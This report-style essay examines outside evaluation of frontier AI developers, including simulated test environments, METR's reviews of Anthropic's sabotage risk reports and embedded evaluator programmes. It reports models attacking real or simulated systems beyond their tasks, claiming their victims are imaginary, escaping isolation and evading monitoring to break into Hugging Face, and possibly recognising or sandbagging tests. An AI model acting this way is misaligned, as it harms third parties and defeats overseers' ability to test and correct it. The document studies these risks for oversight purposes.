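Evaluators can contain an agent completely by simulating the whole world around it. AISI did this before the release of GPT-6 Astra, using another model to invent the result of every action, so nobody outside the test could be harmed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. But recognition is again a problem, because a model that correctly identifies a simulation could reasonably conclude that its actions have no victims.

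Anthropic ran into this problem when it recreated the conditions in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of the simulated runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. The 30% might therefore reflect a real danger or the models' ability to tell when an exercise is harmless.

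Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, argue that evaluators should not dismiss an attack just because the model said its target was simulated. In AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar behaviour in models from other developers. A model that tends to decide its victims are imaginary whenever this suits its task may do the same when they are real, as Mythos 5 did in July. An evaluator who discounts every attack that follows a mention of simulation could therefore miss the models that reason this way.

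Deeper access can help distinguish the possibilities. Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the environment was real made little difference to its actions until they became unambiguous. The researchers also examined the model's activations and found weak evidence that its statements did not always match its internal state. An outsider with suitable transcripts and use of the model could run the first experiment, but examining activations requires access to the model's internals, which only AL3 provides.

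### Hiding the model and hiding the questions

Developers want to keep their models secret, and evaluators often want to keep their test questions secret. Ben Bucknall, Robert Trager and Michael Osborne argued in a 2025 position paper that effective outside evaluation of proprietary systems requires mutual privacy. Ordinary API access protects only the developer, because the evaluator's prompts pass through the developer's computers, where the developer could in principle read them.

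This can distort later results in either direction. If a model can work out the answers to half the questions in a test and has memorised a random fifth of all the answers, it will score about 60% instead of 50%. In a test of dangerous abilities, this error is at least on the side of caution. But a developer that wanted a lower tier could train the model to fail on the kinds of question the developer had seen, while leaving most of the underlying ability in place. Government evaluators may have another reason to keep their questions secret, because the questions could contain classified or hazardous information.

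The usual way to protect an evaluator's prompts is for the developer to agree not to store them or use them in training. A contract can impose penalties for breaking the agreement, but the evaluator still has to trust the developer because a breach would be hard to detect from outside.

A secure enclave offers stronger protection. It is a sealed part of a computer's hardware whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The developer and the evaluator first agree on the software that will run the test. The developer sends in its model and the evaluator sends in its questions, both encrypted, and the hardware produces a signed statement showing that the agreed software is running. Only results that both sides have approved leave the enclave.

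This arrangement works best for tests with simple scores. For long tasks, evaluators need to read what the model did, as METR found with Sol, and the transcripts may contain reasoning that the developer wants to keep private. The evaluator and developer would then have to agree on how much of each transcript to release, which brings back some of the original conflict. Charnock and colleagues also note that current enclaves require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

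The other main proposal is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The developer would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its model, run the test, and prove that the model with that fingerprint produced the answers. If the developer later supplied similar proofs for the released product, outsiders could confirm that it had not substituted a different version. But the developer would normally need to see the questions to run the test, so this method keeps the model confidential but not the evaluator's questions. Such proofs also take far more computing than the test itself, and Charnock and colleagues expect privacy tools will need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for very large models.

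Until then, evaluators can hold back some of their questions. If a new model does much better on questions that earlier versions have seen than on fresh ones of equal difficulty, it has probably learned some of the answers. If it does much worse on the seen questions, someone may have trained it to fail them. Evaluators can use each fresh question this way only once, so they have to keep writing new ones.

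## What does a review of a lab's own evaluations establish?

Outsiders can judge a developer's tests without running any of their own. The developer sets out its evidence and argues that the risk is low, and the outsiders check whether the evidence supports the argument. This avoids running a dangerous model on an outside server, and a small team can finish in one to three months. Such reviews are good at finding weak arguments but much worse at finding missing or false facts, because nearly all the facts come from the developer.

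METR published six of these reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, one on experiments by OpenAI and five on Anthropic's written arguments about risk. METR distinguishes these reviews from a full outside assessment, in which it would build its own case for or against a model's safety instead of criticising someone else's.

The OpenAI review covered the design of an experiment, the worst-case retraining of gpt-oss. METR, one of the outside reviewers, later published its own summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's response, so readers did not have to rely on OpenAI alone to learn which advice it had adopted and which it had declined. The review also took place before the experiment was finished, when OpenAI could still fix any flaws the reviewers found. After an experiment is finished, reviewers who find a flaw can only tell people to trust the result less. But even good advice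 on a method doesn't show that the developer then carried out the method correctly.

### From a draft to a verdict

The reviews of Anthropic dealt with whole arguments. The first argument was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025 posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a misaligned model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for obligations it might later take on under its Responsible Scaling Policy.

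The report covers nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data. Anthropic also claimed more generally that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the access its team had. On August 20, Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of the report, including passages it planned to remove before publication. The team also received an internal review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out a higher level of autonomy. It could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel and ask Apollo Research about its tests of an early version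 of Opus 4.

METR then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, which it calls an assurance checklist. For example, one assumption was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a relevant ability, and another was that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on tests. METR also asked whether its access was good enough to get performance close to the best Anthropic had seen internally.

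METR had used a similar checklist for OpenAI's GPT-5. METR reported in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers had made it more confident that its own test results were not misleading. A written answer is not proof, but it is easier to hold a company accountable for a specific false statement than for saying nothing. METR also asked Anthropic to let employees read its answers, which gave anyone who knew an answer was wrong a chance to object.

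METR rated each main claim in the report on whether Anthropic had given enough information, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. It graded its objections as minor, significant or critical, where a critical objection would probably overturn the report's main conclusion. METR raised no critical objections in this review or the next two.

Anthropic revised the report while METR was reviewing it. An earlier draft of the review had 17 minor and 6 significant objections, and the final version had 9 minor and 3 significant ones. These numbers are only a rough measure of how much the report improved, because some of the final objections were new and Anthropic had dealt with some of the old ones in conversation.

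### Agreement on the pilot report

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was low, but it objected to parts of Anthropic's argument. It could have made many of these objections without private access, just from experience with models and a careful reading. For example, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 was probably bad at executing complex plans, partly because people could easily trick it into breaking its rules. METR thought this was barely any evidence, since a model that is easy to trick may still be capable.

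Anthropic also reported that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes. METR thought a very expensive setup, such as one that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts, might let the model do hour-long software tasks reliably. It did not think this would make Opus 4 dangerous, because the setup would be impractical and hour-long tasks require far less ability than sabotage would. METR objected to Anthropic's evidence but accepted its conclusion.

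METR and Anthropic disagreed mainly about hidden reasoning. Anthropic relied partly on monitoring what the model wrote as it worked. METR replied that a model might pursue a bad goal by something like instinct, without ever writing the goal down, especially if training had punished the model for writing such thoughts. METR therefore considered Anthropic overconfident about both its monitoring and its alignment tests, but still thought a serious hidden problem in Opus 4 unlikely.

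METR's private questions to Anthropic uncovered a mistake that no one could have found by reading the report. Anthropic initially answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR attributed the mistake to miscommunication inside the company, so nobody seems to have acted in bad faith. But other wrong answers given in good faith may have survived because METR had no particular reason to question them.

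METR had few ways to find such errors independently. It arranged to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist, but one interview is a weak check. If a fifth of the relevant staff knew that an answer was wrong, interviewing one randomly chosen employee would have a 20% chance of revealing this, and interviewing ten would have a chance of about 89%. METR's real chances were probably lower, because Anthropic found interviewees by asking for volunteers.

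METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power (the raw amount adjusted for improvements in algorithms) had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. The estimates mattered because Anthropic argued partly from experience with those earlier models, which would have been a poor guide if the increase had been very large.

METR said that it had to assume Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith, and that its current practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

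### Claude Opus 4.6 and the missing upper limit

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026, drew on an unredacted copy of the report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR could also compare Anthropic's account with its own measurement of the model's time horizon and with early results from tests it had not yet released.

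METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it was less satisfied with the argument. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its alignment tests, and METR was uncertain about this. The tests relied heavily on scenarios written by AI, which METR expected models to recognise as artificial. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and thought there could be more, some of it worse.

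METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had given very little evidence of an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do. The main evidence was a small survey of employees, which METR did not expect to reliably catch a dangerous new ability. Anthropic had made few testable predictions about long tasks. It had also not trained the model to conceal its reasoning, which would have been a stronger test of whether the model could do so.

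METR had warned about this in the pilot review, recommending that Anthropic find ways to bound the abilities of models that could do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours. Five months later, the company was still relying mainly on a survey. In both reviews, METR had also raised the problem of models recognising when they are being tested, and cheema still had a similar complaint after the release of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic could correct a sentence within weeks of a review, but it took much longer to produce new evidence.

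Reviewers can also notice an unstated premise that an argument needs. Anthropic had listed the conditions under which its conclusions would extend to later models. METR thought the list should also include the condition that no other major AI developer used a Claude model at scale with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's. A misaligned model might have better opportunities for sabotage at such a developer.

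Some of the most useful information reached METR privately. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more suspicious that Anthropic's other experiments had undiscovered problems. That suspicion seems right, because the error in the published result made the model look more dangerous, and nothing suggests that errors always go that way.

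In another exchange, METR learned that an automated scan of Anthropic's training environments, which looked for incentives to seek power, had failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic said its staff had done a basic check of that 4% and found nothing more worrying. METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor. Anthropic left the details of both exchanges out of its report, so someone reading only the report would not have learned of the failed scan or the flaw in the experiment.

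METR's agreement also depended on evidence from outside Anthropic's argument. METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new displays of ability.

### A survey of 16 employees

In May 2026, METR assessed another Anthropic argument about Opus 4.6. Anthropic claimed that the model could not come close to fully automating research in important fields, and that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was therefore very low. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other fields because it understood AI research best. Opus 4.6 had done too well on most of the company's automated tests for them to show its limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on the survey.

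METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a survey in which sixteen employees considered whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%.

Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted the five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The company then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR proposed a more accurate summary, which said that one person had not answered and the other 15, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

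| Feature of the survey | METR's objection | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer was "below 50%" | The true level of risk could be anywhere from 0% to 50% | Significant |
| Staff had to predict what the model could do with better tools | People are often poorly calibrated about how AI affects their work, especially with a model they have used little | Significant |
| One person never directly answered | Anthropic counted this as a negative answer | Significant |
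| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk | They might feel pressure to lower their estimates | Minor |
| The title and headings framed the survey around ruling out the threshold | Staff might be more inclined to rule it out | Minor |
| There were 16 responses | This is a small sample | Minor |

The answer scale is the most damaging problem. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher, they would have given the same answer as 16 people who put the chance at 1%, so nobody could use the responses to tell an alarming result from a reassuring one. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write a percentage.

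The sample size matters less, but it still limits what a unanimous result could show. If Anthropic had picked the 16 people at random and 10% of its research staff believed the model met the threshold, there would be about a 19% chance that the sample included none of them. In reality, almost a third of the sample gave a higher answer at first.

The follow-up could also create a bias even if everyone behaved honestly. Misreading the question probably led some people to estimate too high and others too low. Anthropic questioned only people who had given high answers, so it could correct only errors that overstated the risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

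METR's scepticism about self-reports came partly from its own trial of experienced programmers, who thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. METR recommended a larger sample, more neutral wording, and a description of how long each person had used the model and what access they had. It also wanted Anthropic to track measures that might give earlier warning, such as the efficiency of its algorithms and its spending on research.

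Even a perfect survey would not have fixed the argument, because Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate research, and METR pointed out that progress might become dangerously fast without full automation. AI could write all the code, run every experiment and analyse the results while people still chose the overall direction. METR also wanted Anthropic to argue explicitly for treating AI research as an early indicator. METR thought this assumption was probably correct, but Anthropic had not shown that AI research would be automated before, for example, work on biological weapons.

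METR found that the evidence in the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. Its own tests suggested that the model could not do this work, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it substantially automating a risky field. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it, which METR found helpful but not sufficient.

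Saying only that METR agreed with Anthropic would therefore be accurate but misleading, because METR's agreement relied partly on outside evidence. Without that evidence, METR would probably have demanded much more information, and it might have rated some of its objections critical if Anthropic had not provided enough.

The review led Anthropic to plan a correction to its description of the unanswered question, so METR wrote a second version of the review that took the expected changes into account. METR (2026) published both versions and recommended the original, which assessed the report as METR had first received it. Readers who saw only the second version could easily have missed how Anthropic had described the survey before the review.

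Whether METR found the mistake depended on which questions it asked. In March it had criticised a small staff survey, apparently the same one, without reporting the missing answer. It learned of the missing answer from correspondence during the later review. The earlier outside review had therefore missed a mistake in the central evidence, even though the reviewers already distrusted that evidence.

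### Just under two

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report led to two more reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) draws only on the internal version of the report and describes itself as relatively lightweight. Mowshowitz, in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), wrote that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. METR had done the same in its earlier reviews.

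METR examined the section on automated research in much more depth, as part of a separate assessment of how fast research at Anthropic was moving. This time it could compare the public report with a private version and extensive internal data. The dispute was over whether AI had doubled the pace of progress, which was the threshold Anthropic had set.

Anthropic said in its public report that AI had significantly sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The news service Benzinga relayed this to investors in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), reporting that the company did not yet believe its work was moving twice as fast.

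The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that an overall figure above two seemed plausible. METR used numbers in the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

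The public sentence accurately stated Anthropic's best guess, but it was misleading because it left out how close the guess was to the threshold and how uncertain Anthropic was about it. Suppose, for illustration, that the only evidence were an estimate of 1.97, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.2. There would then be about a 44% chance that the true figure was above two. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would reduce this chance, but not enough to justify treating the matter as settled.

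A single indicator showing faster progress could not have settled the question either, because progress may also speed up for reasons other than AI. METR was suitably cautious in calling a crossing by July 15 plausible while still rating the catastrophic risk low.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further after reading the separate assessment of research speed. She thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic announced five days after METR's review that it had met the threshold, but it did so with future models in mind and did not concede that METR was right about July.

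This was probably the most valuable finding in any of the five reviews of Anthropic, and METR could not have made it from the public report, because it needed the private estimate and the figures behind it. But the review appeared 16 weeks after July 15, and by then Anthropic had released newer models. A threshold meant to give early warning is less useful if outsiders learn four months afterward that a company may have crossed it.

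The Opus 4.6 review had a similar problem. METR published it in May and said its conclusions did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that METR had already tested in March. Reviewers need time to question a company and check its reasoning, but their conclusions about one model are weak evidence about a much stronger successor.

### Facts taken on trust

Several errors in the reviews came to light because someone asked the right question, and nobody knows how many others remain. A reviewer who receives 20 test results can check whether they support the conclusion, but may have no way to learn that the company ran 25 tests and left out five. The reviewer can ask, as METR did with its checklist, but has to trust the answer.

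Honest companies also lose track of their own data. Anthropic, for example, overlooked some transcripts when it first searched for attacks on real organisations. This is a good reason to ask for the underlying records even when a summary seems complete, because staff who have to gather the records may discover what is missing, as Anthropic's did.

A reviewer also cannot confirm from documents that a test ran as the company described. The documents for the flawed experiment on suspicious side tasks showed nothing unusual until Anthropic mentioned the problems. Irregular's test environment, which had an unnoticed internet connection, is a more serious example. A reviewer would have approved of the isolation described in the written design and had no reason to doubt that it was in place. Discovering the connection would have required testing for it or reading the transcripts.

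Finally, if a developer's own tests don't show that a model lacks an ability, a review of those tests can't show it either. To fill this gap for Opus 4.6, METR drew on its own evaluations and on evidence from public use. Evidence from public use isn't available before a model's release, and Anthropic's August report also covered unreleased models. A developer may use such a model heavily for its own research, which is where some of the risks METR was considering would arise.

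METR has judged the risk to be low every time so far, so it has not had to reach an unwelcome conclusion about a model that a company was determined to keep using. In that situation, the company might answer questions less freely, and the assumption of good faith would matter most and be least safe.

External review has been partly optional as well. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance structure, could request an outside review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz (2026) wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*. He thought it should at least do so next time. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the more ambitious aim of closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own.

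### What readers could check for themselves

Most people will never see a private risk report, but they could find some of the same faults if developers published more about their tests. Reporting standards, such as the proposed STREAM standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, are meant to help by giving outsiders a list of details to look for. The list makes it easier to notice when a developer has left one out.

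Publishing a few more details about Anthropic's survey would have made its flaws easier to find. Anthropic disclosed in the Opus 4.6 system card that five people had initially given higher answers. If it had also published the exact question and the possible responses, readers could have seen that the lowest answer allowed for a chance of almost 50%. A table of the answers before and after follow-up, with a row for missing responses, would probably have exposed the miscount. None of this would have required access to a model or to commercially sensitive data.

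A good standard would also ask developers to state, before running a test, which results would change their minds. A developer that has done this can't easily explain away an awkward result afterwards. METR complained that Anthropic never specified how often, or in what way, a model would have to misbehave to count as evidence of dangerous goals. In the pilot review, METR had similarly asked Anthropic to identify the evidence its conclusion depended on.

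For numerical results, the most useful additions may be the central estimate, its range of uncertainty and its distance from the threshold. With those figures, readers of the August report could have recognised a near miss without METR's help. Developers could also report how many runs failed or were excluded, as with the 4% of training environments that Anthropic's scan did not cover.

Standards help less when the missing information is sensitive. Anthropic might reasonably decline to publish some measures of its research speed because they could help competitors, and readers would then know only that something had been left out. A reviewer with private access can judge whether the withheld information changes the conclusion.

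A developer could also give inaccurate information for every item on the list. Readers can check whether the reported numbers are consistent, but they cannot compare them with the original answers or transcripts. A reviewer could make that comparison for a small random sample, if the developer let the reviewer choose it. If 10% of a test's recorded results were wrong, checking 30 randomly chosen results against the transcripts would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one error, and would take far less time than rerunning the whole test.

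## What more can be checked from inside the company?

Outside evaluators have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Some of the most severe risks may arise while only the developer is using the model. For example, the model might try to corrupt the training of its successor. Other risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every place the model runs and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. Apollo's third reason is that models can recognise tests, so good results on a finished model may be misleading.

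Apollo's main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's models got out of their isolated environment during internal tests, evaded the company's monitoring and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testing the final version could not have prevented this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The incident is weaker evidence for Apollo's remedy of putting outside evaluators inside the company. They might have noticed the weak containment, or they might have missed it as OpenAI's own staff did. Apollo also had an interest in the question, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

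Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that evaluators should have access to internal systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar risk assessments, normally in the company's offices. One of their arguments is that working on site is more secure. A developer that gives remote evaluators deep access has to send credentials over the internet, where attackers may steal them. On the developer's premises, evaluators can use company devices in a secure room, so the developer can show them more with less danger of a leak. Such arrangements are normal in other fields. European Central Bank inspectors, for instance, work in lockable offices at the bank they are inspecting and can read its systems but not change them.

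People who work in an office also learn things by accident, from overheard conversations or a colleague's screen. Developers worry that this knowledge could reach a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest requiring evaluators to wait before joining a competitor, and point out that an evaluator bound by such a rule might be a smaller risk than an employee who can change jobs freely.

Evaluators who work on site can still have limited access. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could ask how OpenAI had compiled the data they were analysing, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first proved limited. But they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they relied on AI agents for much of the analysis, and the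 agents were often unreliable. METR has also tested the systems that monitor internal AI agents at Anthropic and OpenAI, and found weaknesses in both companies' systems.

### Four companies in one month

Before evaluators worked inside the labs, METR tried to assess whole companies from outside. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was making progress. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16.

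METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence by means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). The evidence came from METR's own tests of the shared models and of public ones, information from the companies, their system cards and other published research. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become considerably more robust within months.

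Ordinary capability tests mainly provide evidence about means. Opportunity depends on what permissions a company gives its agents and how closely it watches them, and system cards seldom describe either in much detail. METR also did not tie the exercise to any product release, so a company could not postpone the assessment by holding back a model, and METR could examine models that the company might never sell.

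In this exercise, METR had to rely on each company to identify its most capable models and describe its own monitoring, a limit that only deeper access could remove. The findings were also nine weeks old when METR published them. METR tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026.

### Six evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. According to his statement, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the team is to verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models.

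On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR this access. Six METR staff received company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They had nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it might help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets about computing and training. Instead, it would show this information to evaluators and let them report on the risks. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also working with Anthropic as evaluators, and the company was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

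Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Gyges rejects the comparison, partly because METR has too few staff to check a company like Anthropic. Staff size does matter, because six people with employee-like access can look at almost anything but can look closely at only a few things at a time. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

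### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. The table compares their terms with those of METR's two earlier projects.

| Arrangement | Scope | Duration | Open to inspection | Contact with staff |
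|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Frontier Risk Report (four companies) | Whether internal agents could start a rogue deployment | One-month assessment window | Most capable internal models; information on abilities, internal use, monitoring and pace of progress | Staff at each company worked with METR on the process |
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, including one on the speed of AI research | Eleven weeks for the research-speed assessment; wider access is ongoing | Internal tools and systems; data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and use of AI | About 15 interviews for the research-speed assessment |
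| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control | Four months, with a team of six | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; OpenAI joins the process for others |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | None listed in its terms |
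| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, its monitoring | Two assessments, the first covering one run | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records | As the assessment requires, under OpenAI's general terms |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs; alignment | Continuing collaboration | Model internals | As the assessment requires, under OpenAI's general terms |

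Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that to continue safely, a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never tried it during internal use, and that its reasoning would reveal any attempt. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) turns these claims into the four areas Apollo will examine at OpenAI.

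Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends organising assessments around such claims so that evaluators can verify or falsify them. This helps because everyone knows beforehand what a bad result would look like. But some claims are easier to check than others. One transcript could disprove the third, that no model ever attempted subversion in internal use, but proving it would require examining every use.

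Transluce's task comes closest to inspecting a developer's evaluation practices. OpenAI tests its models for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan to assess how well those tests measure the behaviour they target. Transluce's staff can read raw chains of thought from a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, and can run some of their own tests. They can ask for more access as questions arise, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Both sides intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

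METR can set its own priorities within the training run OpenAI has chosen. It can draw samples from different checkpoints and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. Goodfire's main audience, by contrast, is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work could well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders less assurance than an assessment written for them.

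### Was this what OpenAI promised?

Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to that of an employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme's assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. If someone outside the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

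Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners without being forced to, but concluded that it had not kept Altman's promise. He thought the pilots plausibly met AI companies' weaker pledge, in the White House Accord, to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

OpenAI defends the programme as a beginning, telling NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can ask OpenAI to confirm what they have learned informally. In its announcement, OpenAI describes procedures for setting and revising the scope of an assessment, working in a secure environment on site, settling disputes and handling conflicts of interest. It gives assessors some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. The company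 had already set out four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

At least one proposed standard existed by then. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have access equivalent to that of a company's highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data from customers and other outsiders. It also calls for candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff. OpenAI's terms clearly fall short of this standard.

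How much the shortfall matters depends on the question. Transluce can probably judge whether a test for deception is good without reading Slack. It would have much more trouble finding out that OpenAI had a better test and had stopped using it, or that the staff who ran the test did not believe the results, because people tend to mention such things in conversation. An evaluator with a narrow scope and a list of approved contacts can answer the questions in the agreement, but is less likely to come across questions that nobody thought to include.

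### How fast is research at Anthropic moving?

METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic shows what deeper access can add. Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends partly on how much AI has sped up the company's progress. An outside red team could not measure that speedup by questioning a model, because much of the evidence is in the company's records.

A METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, which amounts to roughly half a year of one person's work. The team interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmark scores, the computing power used for training, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for analysing data.

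The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before. METR's claim is narrower. It covers tasks with clear goals, and METR was unsure how closely progress on those tasks tracks wider ability.

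The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared the index's growth rate since October 2025 with its earlier rate. The results below appear in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Method | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
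| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

By the main estimate, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The second row is a reason for caution, because a confidence interval accounts for noise in the data but not for the analyst's decisions, such as which models to include. Here, some defensible decisions make most of the acceleration disappear. The benchmarks also have fewer difficult questions left, which makes recent progress harder to measure.

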